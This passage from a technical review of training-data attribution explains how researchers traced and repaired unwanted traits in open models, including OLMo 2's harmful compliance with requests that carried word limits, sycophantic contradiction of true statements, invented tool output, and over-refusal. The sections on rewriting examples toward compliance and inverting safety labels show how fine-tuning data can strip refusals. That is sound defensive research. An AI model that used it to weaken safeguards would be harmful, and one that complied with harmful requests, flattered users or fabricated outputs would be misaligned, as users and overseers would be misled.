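The first sum is the usual estimate. The second is large when examples push the weights in similar directions, as near-duplicates do. On six small dataset-model pairs, the corrected scores tracked the results of retraining much better than the plain sum did. Heo and colleagues also used influence to choose instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing by the standard scores did worse than choosing at random, because the top examples tend to repeat one another. Choosing by the corrected scores beat earlier influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks.

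This correction can't help with the flattery data. Small removals change nothing there, so every derivative at the full dataset, including the second derivatives, is zero.

### Harmful text that standard influence missed

Li and colleagues also tested whether influence functions can find harmful examples in fine-tuning data. They mixed 20 harmful examples with increasing numbers of benign ones and looked for the example that had most influenced a harmful answer. The table shows, for Llama 2 7B, how often the top-ranked example was harmful. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian.

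| Method | 50% of data harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gradients | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

In the last column, a random pick would be harmful 8% of the time, so two of the methods did far worse than chance. For an answer about insider trading, they returned an explanation of linear regression, probably because a few benign examples with very large gradients score high for almost any answer. The similarity method looks nearly perfect only when judged by its top-ranked example. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, its top 20 contained about half of them on Llama and 16% on Mistral 7B.

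Li and colleagues also object that changes in weights are a poor guide to behavior. They found that harmful and benign fine-tuning moved Llama's weights equally far, but only the harmful fine-tuning made it comply with harmful requests. This objection is weaker than their others, because an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as the distance.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with toxic text in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents by their average influence on a set of toxic completions, and retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half the data lowered toxicity by a third but raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

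Their remedy has three parts. They subtract each example's influence on non-toxic completions, which cancels the contribution of ordinary words and punctuation. They score single tokens, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. And instead of deleting the flagged tokens $T$, which make up 2% of the data, they train the model to avoid them by minimizing

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log P(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log P(x_j\mid x_{<j}).$$

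The second sum falls when the flagged tokens become less likely. For Pythia-1B, the method lowered the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 59% to 6.5%. When clean documents replaced those that a toxicity classifier had flagged, the chance fell only to 36%. The method also raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, but this increase nearly vanished when Coalson and colleagues applied the method during later fine-tuning.

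The 6.5% doesn't prove that the scores found the cause, because the penalty teaches the model something that the original data didn't contain. Coalson and colleagues found evidence of this in the activations. They computed a toxicity direction for the ordinary model and one for the IF-GUIDE model. Adding the direction made the ordinary model more toxic. In the IF-GUIDE model, adding it had no effect, but subtracting it drove toxicity to the maximum, so the model seems to have learned to suppress toxic text. The filtering methods in the comparison only remove text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the scores' quality from the effect of the penalty's strength.

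In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked more directly what highly ranked examples contain. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that support a particular grammar rule or fact, then kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the reduced one got wrong. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, while a simple word search scored 100%. K-FAC did better than plain gradient similarity on all four grammar rules, so accounting for curvature seems to help.

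Facts were harder to trace. Among the ten Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Most of the highly ranked sentences were related to the query, even when they lacked the property being tested. Editing such examples could still be a useful way to change what a model learns.

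### Four things to do with 1,600 examples

Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 7B on the same 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data. They measured the behavior $\phi$ as the average log probability of a one-sentence refusal to each of 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

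They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and took 1,600 from each end, or 2.5% of the data. They call the top group "helpful" and the bottom group "harmful" because the original responses should strengthen and weaken abstention, respectively. In one helpful example, the response is a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In one harmful example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison.

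Luo and colleagues then deleted each group, doubled its weight in training, or rewrote its responses in one of two directions. To encourage abstention, they replaced each response with one of 80 stock refusals. To discourage it, they used 20 stock statements of willingness to comply, none of which included an answer. They did the same to groups of random examples.

Every run used the same data order, so reshuffling can't explain the differences between runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that an example received a high influence score when the model saw it early in training and a much lower one when the model saw it later, so a result from one order may not hold in another.

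Deletion and doubled weight had small and erratic effects. They didn't reliably beat random selection, and sometimes they moved abstention the wrong way. Changing the weight or the number of examples revealed no consistent trend. Rewriting worked much better. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten as refusals | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
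|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting examples chosen by influence had an effect 2 to 16 points larger than rewriting random ones. Rewriting the chosen examples toward compliance lowered abstention, again by more than rewriting random ones the same way. In both directions, the effect generally grew as the number of rewritten examples increased from 800 to 3,200.

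The models also refused more questions they could have answered. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% with helpful examples and 68% with harmful ones, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The gains were largest for unknown answers and false premises, the two kinds of question used to compute influence. On questions that left out necessary context, influential examples often did worse than random ones, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

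Rewriting helpful examples often caused a large change early in training that then faded, while the effect of rewriting harmful examples tended to build up slowly and was larger by the end. Gemma was the exception, because rewriting helpful examples had a much larger final effect than rewriting harmful ones. Gemma's harmful group also shared 12% to 15% of its examples with the *helpful* groups of the other three models, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The two ends of the ranking may be partly reversed in Gemma, although Luo and colleagues do not call the overlap an explanation.

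They also compared influence with projection onto a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Influential examples from both ends lay further along this direction than the average example but weren't the most extreme. Rewriting the most extreme examples toward compliance worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting them toward refusal added little, probably because many of them already contained refusals. To strengthen a trait, an investigator therefore needs prompts where the trait would be appropriate but the current response doesn't show it. In further tests on OLMo 2 1B, influence also outperformed several other gradient-based scores, most of which performed about as well as random selection.

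None of these alternatives was an LLM judge asked to find unanswerable questions with overconfident answers, which would be the most informative comparison.

### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B, this time using refusals of 300 harmful prompts to compute influence. The table shows the safety scores on three of their tests after rewriting. Higher scores are safer.

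| Test, with score on original data | Rewritten toward | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (79%) | refusal | 88% | 83% | 80% |
| | compliance | 33% | 47% | 35% |
| HarmBench (84%) | refusal | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| | compliance | 42% | 58% | 63% |
| Do Anything Now (69%) | refusal | 75% | 70% | 67% |
| | compliance | 57% | 55% | 52% |

Rewriting examples again had a far larger effect than deleting them or doubling their weight, both of which left the WildJailbreak score between 76% and 79%. The advantage of choosing examples by influence is less consistent here. On three of five tests of harmful requests, rewriting the helpful group toward compliance did clearly more damage than rewriting random examples. It did about the same damage on WildJailbreak and less on Do Anything Now. A model can evidently unlearn refusal from 1,600 compliant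 responses even when the examples aren't carefully chosen.

Rewriting the helpful group toward refusal also cut the XSTest score from 52% to 25%. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the model refusing harmless requests. But rewriting the same group toward compliance also gave 25%, so the combined score can't show which kind of mistake increased.

### A cause and a point of leverage

Rewriting can succeed even if the original responses had no effect on the trait. Suppose an example consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and an investigator replaces $y$ with $\tilde y$. This amounts to deleting one example and adding another, so to first order the behavior changes by

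$$\Delta\phi\approx\frac1n\big[I(x,\tilde y)-I(x,y)\big].$$

The original response contributed to the behavior only to the extent that $I(x,y)$ differs from zero. Suppose a confident answer to an unanswerable question has an influence of −1 on abstention, and a refusal in its place would have an influence of 5. Deleting the example raises abstention by $1/n$. Rewriting it raises abstention by $6/n$, and five sixths of that increase comes from the new response. If the original influence were zero, deletion would do nothing, but rewriting would still raise abstention by $5/n$.

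This may be much of what happened in Luo's experiment. A model could answer unanswerable questions because its pretraining text is full of answers and contains few admissions of ignorance. A few hundred overconfident fine-tuning examples would then make little difference, and deleting them would change almost nothing. Replacing the answers in those examples with refusals would still have a large effect, even if the examples didn't cause the overconfidence, because refusals learned on those prompts carry over to similar questions.

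The formula does predict one of the results. Replacing a harmful response with a refusal both removes a push away from abstention and adds one toward it, so rewriting harmful examples should help more than rewriting helpful ones. It did in three of the four models, which is some evidence that the sign of the score is informative. However, the helpful group already contained refusals, so replacing its responses with other refusals would change less even if the sign were uninformative.

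Luo and colleagues use influence only to decide where to intervene, and they say explicitly that the rewriting result doesn't test the local prediction. Their deletion experiments are closer to such a test, but they removed only 2.5% of the data, or 5% at most, and relied on single runs, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Paulo and colleagues found. Neither the failed deletions nor the successful rewriting therefore shows whether the scores were right.

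A developer who only wants a repair can often ignore the difference. Rewriting examples keeps their prompts in the training data. Luo and colleagues also found that a ranking from OLMo 2 1B generally beat random selection on the three other models, and reusing a ranking saves compute. But rewriting requires the developer to know what the right response looks like, and a stock refusal is a crude substitute.

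An investigator looking for the cause of a trait should replace the suspected responses with neutral ones, which lack the suspected feature but don't teach its opposite. Removing a feature from the training responses doesn't always reduce it in the model. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markup from their training responses, and the model used bold as often as before. If the trait weakens more after neutral replacement than after the same change to random examples, the original responses helped cause it. If the trait changes only when the new responses teach the opposite, rewriting those examples can repair it, but the cause may lie in other examples or in what the model learned before fine-tuning.

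## Harmful compliance in OLMo 2, traced to its preference data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the bad examples themselves. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traces a shift that nobody planted. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published the paper. The shift occurred in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the nonprofit institute Ai2. Before preference training, the model refused a certain kind of harmful request. Afterward it complied, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

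### A change that the safety average barely showed

Xiao and Aranguri came across the behavior in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They picked 120 prompts that combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction, had the model answer each one 100 times, and used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from after preference training gave harmful answers far more often than the one from before it. On one request for disinformation about a business, the earlier checkpoint never complied, while the later one complied 95% of the time when the prompt set a word limit and refused every time when it didn't. The increase also appeared on a second set of prompts with more natural wording, and it was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

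Ai2's own safety tests gave little sign of this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, lists the 7B model's average safety score as 94.6 before preference training and 93.7 after. A trait panel can detect a conditional change like this one only if some of its prompts contain the condition, and few people would think to add word limits to a safety test.

### Matching the behavior to the data

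The method extends persona vectors to preference data. It compares the answers of two checkpoints, rather than one model's answers under two system prompts.

Xiao and Aranguri first looked for prompts that isolate the behavior. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, to which they added formatting instructions from a list of 12. Both checkpoints answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity. They kept only the 150 requests where the later checkpoint gave toxic answers with the formatting instruction and all the other answers scored zero.

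For each of these prompts $p$, the *earlier* checkpoint then read both checkpoints' responses. If $h$ stands for its average activations at layer 20, the **behavior difference vector** is

$$b(p)=h(p,\,y_{\text{after}})-h(p,\,y_{\text{before}}).$$

The average of the 150 vectors is a trait direction $v$, which Xiao and Aranguri call the probe. Each preference pair has a corresponding **datapoint difference vector**, the accepted response minus the rejected one:

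$$d_i=h(x_i,\,y_w)-h(x_i,\,y_l).$$

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $v$. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Since the same checkpoint processes all the text, the vectors reflect differences between responses, not between two sets of weights.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, one for compliance and one for length, and that $v=(3,1)$.

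| Pair | $d_i$ | Dot product with $v$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted response complies, rejected one refuses | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Accepted response is a bit more compliant and much longer | (1, 9) | 12 | 0.42 |
| First pair with its labels swapped | (−1, 0) | −3 | −0.95 |

The cosine ignores the vectors' magnitudes, so a pair can't score high just because its two responses differ a lot. A plain dot product would rank the long answer first. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score.

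In the real data, the highest score was 0.59. The prompts in the top pairs mostly ask for crude or sexual fiction, with detailed instructions on tone and format, and in each pair the accepted response complies while the rejected one refuses. The pattern is reversed in the lowest-ranked pairs, which have scores down to −0.63. One of them rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, a request that seems harmless, so the score seems to track compliance more than harm.

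To check the direction, Xiao and Aranguri added $v$ to the earlier checkpoint's activations. The checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its answers hardly changed when the same requests had no such instruction. This is good evidence that the direction captures this behavior rather than a general loss of refusal. But they used the same 120 prompts to choose the layer and to grade the repairs, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

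### A toxicity judge and LESS

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other rankings. In the simpler one, GPT-5-mini rates the toxicity of each response from 0 to 100, and the pairs are ranked by how much more toxic the accepted response is than the rejected one. Because the behavior depends on a formatting instruction, they also tried scoring how well the response followed instructions, but this did no better.

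The other is LESS, a gradient method that Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for choosing instruction data. It estimates what one training step on an example would do to the loss on a set of target examples. A step with learning rate $\eta$ on example $i$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the target examples, their loss changes by about

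$$-\eta\; g_i\cdot\bar g.$$

When the two gradients point the same way, training on the example also teaches the target behavior. LESS makes this comparison at several checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ and averages the results:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\cos\big(\tilde g_i(\theta_k),\,\bar g(\theta_k)\big).$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the gradient after Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales it for each weight. Unlike an influence function, the score doesn't involve a Hessian.

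To adapt LESS to preference training, Xiao and Aranguri used the gradient of the DPO loss, which depends on both responses in a pair. Their targets were the same 150 prompts, each with a harmful response marked as accepted and a harmless one as rejected. They trained a low-rank adapter on 5% of the data to obtain the checkpoints, then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. These shortcuts make LESS practical to run, but the gradients come from a much smaller training run than the one being studied, so a more faithful version might have done better.

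### Removing 30,000 pairs

For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked pairs from the dataset of 378,000 and repeated preference training from the earlier checkpoint. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking reduced the rate of harmful answers the most, by a relative 63%. A rate of 40%, for example, would fall to about 15%.

At the smallest removal size, the toxicity judge and LESS both outperformed the probe, possibly because the pairs closest to an average direction resemble one another, which makes the first few thousand largely redundant. Heo and colleagues found a similar problem when they chose training data by influence. A developer who can remove only 3,000 pairs should probably use the judge.

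The experiment included a random control, but the 63% figure is relative to training on the full dataset. Shorter training can't explain much of the effect, because removing 30,000 pairs shortens training by only 8%. Xiao and Aranguri don't mention repeating the runs with other seeds, so the ranking of the three methods is less certain than the large reduction.

Judging by its size, the dataset Xiao and Aranguri used may have been the 13B model's rather than the 7B model's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the 7B model's preference data came from 366,700 prompts and the 13B model's from 377,700. Xiao and Aranguri's comparisons would still be fair, because they retrained the baseline on the same data, but the responsible pairs might differ slightly from those that shaped the released 7B model.

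Filtering had no noticeable effect on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, or on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The filtered models refused slightly more harmless requests on XSTest, which was predictable because some of the removed pairs had presumably taught the model not to refuse too much. Filtering still reduced harmful answers when Xiao and Aranguri attached two varied formatting instructions to each request, but they tested only ten requests this way.

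### What the search cost

Scoring the full dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. The tenfold saving over LESS is consistent with the timings that Kowal and colleagues reported for activation-based scores.

However, the $30 doesn't include finding the 150 prompts needed to build the probe. In that search, two checkpoints answer 8,000 requests 100 times each, with and without formatting instructions, producing 3.2 million answers for GPT-5-mini to score. The judge ranking needed only 756,000 scores, two for each pair. At the same price per answer, the search would have cost about $2,100, or less if the answers were shorter. LESS also needs these prompts, but the judge doesn't. The probe is therefore clearly cheaper than the judge only if an investigator already has suitable prompts or reuses the probe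 on more data.

Retraining also costs more than ranking. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the recipe OLMo 2 follows, reports that preference training of its 8B model took 10 hours on eight H100s. At the same hourly price, each removal test would cost $200.

### Swapping the labels

Since the top pairs seemed to have reversed labels, Xiao and Aranguri also tried keeping all the pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000. Harmful answers fell by 78%. GSM8K scores dropped slightly, and the drop grew as they swapped more pairs.

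In DPO, swapping a pair has about twice the effect of deleting it, at least at the start of training. Let $m$ be the difference in brackets in the DPO loss, which measures how far the model has moved toward the accepted response relative to the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its slope at $m=0$ is $-\beta/2$, or $+\beta/2$ with the labels swapped. Deleting the pair removes a push toward compliance, and swapping it also adds an equal push toward refusal. The measured gain from swapping was much less than twice the gain from deleting, but a reduction can't exceed 100%, so the comparison is a weak test of the formula.

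Some of the 78% could be due to what the model learns from the new labels, as with Luo and colleagues' rewritten examples, so the removal test is better evidence about the cause.

Inverted safety labels can produce this kind of shift. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that preference training with deliberately inverted harmlessness labels raised the success rate of harmful requests to 27%, compared with 11% for normally trained models. The rate rose with the number of training steps before leveling off. Inverting *helpfulness* labels raised it only to 15%, so noisy labels in general don't seem to be enough.

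Relabeling has also worked on human votes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing the better of two chatbot answers on the website LMArena tend to vote against refusals. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without lowering general performance.

### Dropping the models that wrote the responses

Twenty language models wrote the responses in OLMo 2's preference data, so an investigator can also look for the models whose responses caused the harmful compliance. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the share of each model's accepted responses that appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. At best, this reduced harmful answers by 84%, with no significant change on GSM8K.

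That is the largest reduction of the three, but the method behind it identifies the cause least precisely. If the twenty models contributed equally, dropping four would remove 37% of the pairs, or about 140,000, which is far more than 30,000. To tell whether the choice of models mattered, one would have to compare the result with that of dropping four models at random. Xiao and Aranguri tried four rankings, and each picked a different set of four models. The 84% comes from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 behavior vectors and keeps the highest similarity. It is the best of the four results, so some of its lead may be luck.

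### Why compliance won the comparison

The labels may look reversed only when judged on safety, which was not one of the rating criteria. In the *Tulu 3* recipe, several models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the accepted response, and a random lower-rated one becomes the rejected response. OLMo 2 used the same four criteria.

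A harmful story that keeps to its word limit might get 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following and 4 for each of the other two criteria, an average of 4.5. A polite refusal might get 1 for each of the first two and 5 for each of the others, an average of 3. The harmful story would then win even though the judge had applied its criteria correctly. A different judge probably wouldn't have helped. The Tülu 3 team compared five judge models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the safety scores of the resulting models were all between 61.6 and 62.8.

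The recipe may also explain why the formatting instruction mattered. The Tülu 3 preference data include about 65,000 prompts that the developers made by adding constraints to ordinary instructions. Training on many such pairs could teach a model to put satisfying a constraint above everything else in the prompt. This is a guess, but retraining without the constrained prompts would test it.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a later developer filled the gap in the criteria. For the safety prompts in its preference data, the developer used a separate judge prompt that scored responses only on safety, from 1 to 5. It used a pair only if the better response scored above 3.

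### Why the search worked here

Ai2 had released the checkpoints from before and after preference training, which narrowed the search to one stage and one dataset. In most investigations, the cause could lie in any training stage. The data also came in pairs that differed in exactly the relevant way.

The data was also well suited to filtering because it contained both pairs that rewarded compliance and pairs that rewarded refusal, and the model's behavior probably depended on the balance between them. If 50,000 pairs pushed toward compliance and 30,000 pushed equally hard toward refusal, removing 20,000 of the compliance pairs would balance the two. The flattery case had a threshold instead, so even large removals could have no effect. Refusal was also the one behavior that Rosser and Lee managed to change by filtering OLMo 3's data.

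Another, more general reason may be that the result of preference training depends on a sparse subset of the pairs, as the theory in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) predicts. If so, causes in preference data would tend to be more concentrated than causes in supervised fine-tuning data. The paper's main experiments use pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it's unclear how far this extends to other traits.

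Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that the safety-related values of OLMo 3, the next generation of the model, became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. Activation differences on the preference pairs were informative here too, predicting the changes in values without any training, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

### Looking for behaviors that nobody has named

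The probe requires an investigator to know which behavior to look for, so Xiao and Aranguri also tried a method that doesn't. They took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and random pairs from the training data, computed their difference vectors, and made a table of the similarity between every prompt and every pair. Then they grouped the rows and columns with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups.

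Some of the resulting clusters captured harmless changes, such as different formatting and longer greetings. Others contained harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint had refused and the later one had answered. Some of the training pairs linked to these requests rewarded compliance, but others rewarded refusal, so deleting all of them would also remove examples that counter the harmful behavior.

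The clustering did not isolate the role of formatting, because the harmful clusters mixed requests with and without formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that the method would have rediscovered the original behavior by itself. Someone also has to read the clusters and recognize that something is wrong. Rare behaviors are hard to find this way. If one prompt in a thousand triggers a behavior, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about one example, which isn't enough to form a cluster.

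This clustering also works only after training, because it needs the later checkpoint's answers. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between accepted and rejected responses in Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, and used these features to predict what a model would learn. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes for features common across the dataset, but 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up about 0.1% of the data.

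The predictions again included compliance with harmful requests, and preference training did weaken refusals in all four models they tested, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ai2 (2026) describes this regression as partly traceable to pairs that reward compliance. Filtering was not the most reliable repair. Bhalla and colleagues did better by changing the reward for each response $y$ to

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y),$$

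where $s$ measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted feature and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A large enough $\lambda$ can teach the opposite lesson, so this success, like that of label swapping, says little about the cause.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes behaviors that no ordinary panel of tests would cover. The team expected preference training to make the model more sycophantic, but general tests showed almost no change. Sycophancy had increased only in replies to nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics. The model had also learned to add invented links to answers on sensitive topics, and to write a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

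These behaviors were easier to find than to fix. For four of them, the best intervention reduced the problem on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links, and it was partial. Even after Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction, preference training still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the genre from those stories, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones rewarding fan fiction in general, strengthened what it had learned.

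## Tülu 3 and the contradiction of true statements

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answers, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The model can evidently do the sum, but something in the question makes it contradict the user first. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to how developers assemble the data for post-training, meaning all the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The data come in separate chunks, and one chunk might teach coding, another refusal, and another correcting false claims. The prompts in a chunk also share accidental features, such as a fixed phrasing, and the model may learn to produce the chunk's behavior whenever a prompt has those features. They call this *chunky post-training*.

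In OLMo 2's preference data, many of the top-ranked pairs rewarded compliance with requests the model should have refused, so removing them was an obvious fix. With chunky data, the model can learn the wrong thing from the examples together even when each one is correct.

### Searching for failures

To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), which works just by prompting a model and reading its answers. An investigator describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF draws up to five prompt features from a long list (for example, the prompt is in Russian), and a language model writes a prompt with all of them. The tested model answers, and an LLM judge scores the failure from 0 to 100. In the next round, SURF is more likely to draw features of the prompts that led to the worst failures.

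Of the 75 outputs that SURF returned for Tülu 3, Ai2's open assistant built on Llama 3.1, 85% failed by contradicting true statements. The failure rate was 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

These percentages don't measure how often users encounter the problem. SURF typically writes 360 prompts per round for 5 to 15 rounds, in 15 parallel runs, and keeps the worst of the resulting 27,000 to 81,000 prompts. If the 64 or so failures for Tülu 3 were the only ones in the whole search, the failure rate would be between 0.08% and 0.24%, even though SURF was searching for failures. The real rate in the search was probably higher, but the 85% doesn't measure it. Comparing models is a bit safer because the search was the same for all of them, but the list of features came from Tülu 3's own fine-tuning prompts, which may have made its failures easier to find.

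The failures are repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. In most of their experiments, the models failed tens of percent of the time, and the rewording made little difference.

Text before the question made a larger difference. Claude models failed much less often with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. Tülu 3 also contradicted fewer true statements when other exchanges came first, even if those exchanges were contradictions too. A trait panel that sends bare questions may therefore overstate how often users of a finished product see the trait, and a panel with long instructions may miss a habit that appears without them.

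### From a failing answer to a trigger

SURF finds failures but doesn't explain them, so Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), and applied it to Tülu 3's public fine-tuning data.

TURF first describes each of about 940,000 fine-tuning examples. A language model writes ten short phrases about the prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten about the response, such as "provides code examples". Another model turns each phrase into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings are close together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 9.4 million prompt phrases into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. Using vectors for whole prompts worked less well because it mixed up content and style.

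Suppose a user asks a model to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or less and without code, and the model writes a long answer full of code. TURF then takes four steps.

1. An LLM judge describes the answer in ten phrases without knowing what is wrong with it. A second judge, which does know, picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure. A single judge tended to write things like "didn't follow instructions", which only repeats the complaint.
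2. For each chosen phrase, TURF retrieves the 1,000 response phrases in the training data that are closest in meaning. The examples they come from are the ones that may have taught the model to answer this way.
3. TURF counts how often each group of prompt features appears among those examples. In the mergesort case, 847 of the 1,000 had prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 had prompts that mentioned Python, and 3 had prompts in Korean.
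4. A language model describes the failing prompt in ten phrases too, and TURF matches each phrase to its nearest group. The phrase whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger, which here is the mention of a programming concept.

The result is a sentence a developer can read: when the prompt mentions a programming concept, the model writes code, even if the user didn't ask for any.

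Tülu 3 also writes unrequested code in response to questions unrelated to programming. TURF's suspected trigger was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also credited Ai2 with making other companies' models. The trigger for this was a question about who created an AI model, with a count of only 212.

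The lower count is actually the more striking one. Only 220 examples in the whole dataset concern the model's identity, so 1,000 random examples would contain about 0.2 of them, and 212 is roughly 900 times as many. A very common feature, such as a prompt being in English, could score in the hundreds for almost any behavior. TURF doesn't correct for this, but the correction is simple. If $h(c)$ is the count for group $c$ and $p(c)$ is the share of all training prompts with that feature, the investigator can calculate

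$$\text{lift}(c)=\frac{h(c)/1000}{p(c)}.$$

A lift near 1 means that the feature is no more common among the suspects than anywhere else.

The count is also less useful because it measures how many of the code-filled answers followed a formal prompt, not how many formal prompts were followed by code. A model in use receives the prompt first, so its tendency to answer with code should depend more on the second number. The figure for "elucidate" is closer to what an investigator needs.

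### Testing an explanation in words

Influence functions and activation scores give an investigator a ranked list of examples, and she has to work out what they have in common. TURF names the common feature, so she can test it without retraining by adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the behavior appears.

Murray and colleagues did this with a mathematics dataset that makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of its responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the output. When the researchers added LaTeX markup to questions from another source without changing the meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and got more answers wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct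 mathematics had not removed this behavior.

In a similar test, they gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which had different training, hardly changed. Anyone who rewrites the questions in a trait panel between two measurements could mistake an effect like this for a collateral shift.

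Adding a feature to prompts shows that the model reacts to it, but not which training data caused the reaction. The comparison with Qwen2 does make Tülu 3's own data the likely source.

An explanation in words also relies on a language model to propose the right trigger, and Haiku's answers about arithmetic suggest that a model would miss some triggers. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku about 2+5=7 in some 60 wordings, 20 times each. It always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Writing the 2 as 2.0 made no difference, but writing the 5 as 5.0 cut the denials from 100% to 5%. Across other small sums, Haiku usually accepted those where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in syntax or formatting, and it is hard to imagine a short phrase that would describe all these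 results.

The sparse autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used partly avoids this problem. A language model still has to label each feature before a person can judge it, but it doesn't determine which features exist.

### Benjamin Franklin and the lightning rod

CoCoNot, one of the datasets in Tülu 3's mix, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to reject a user's premise and be less sycophantic. Roughly 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened as described. A typical one asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response points out that he didn't.

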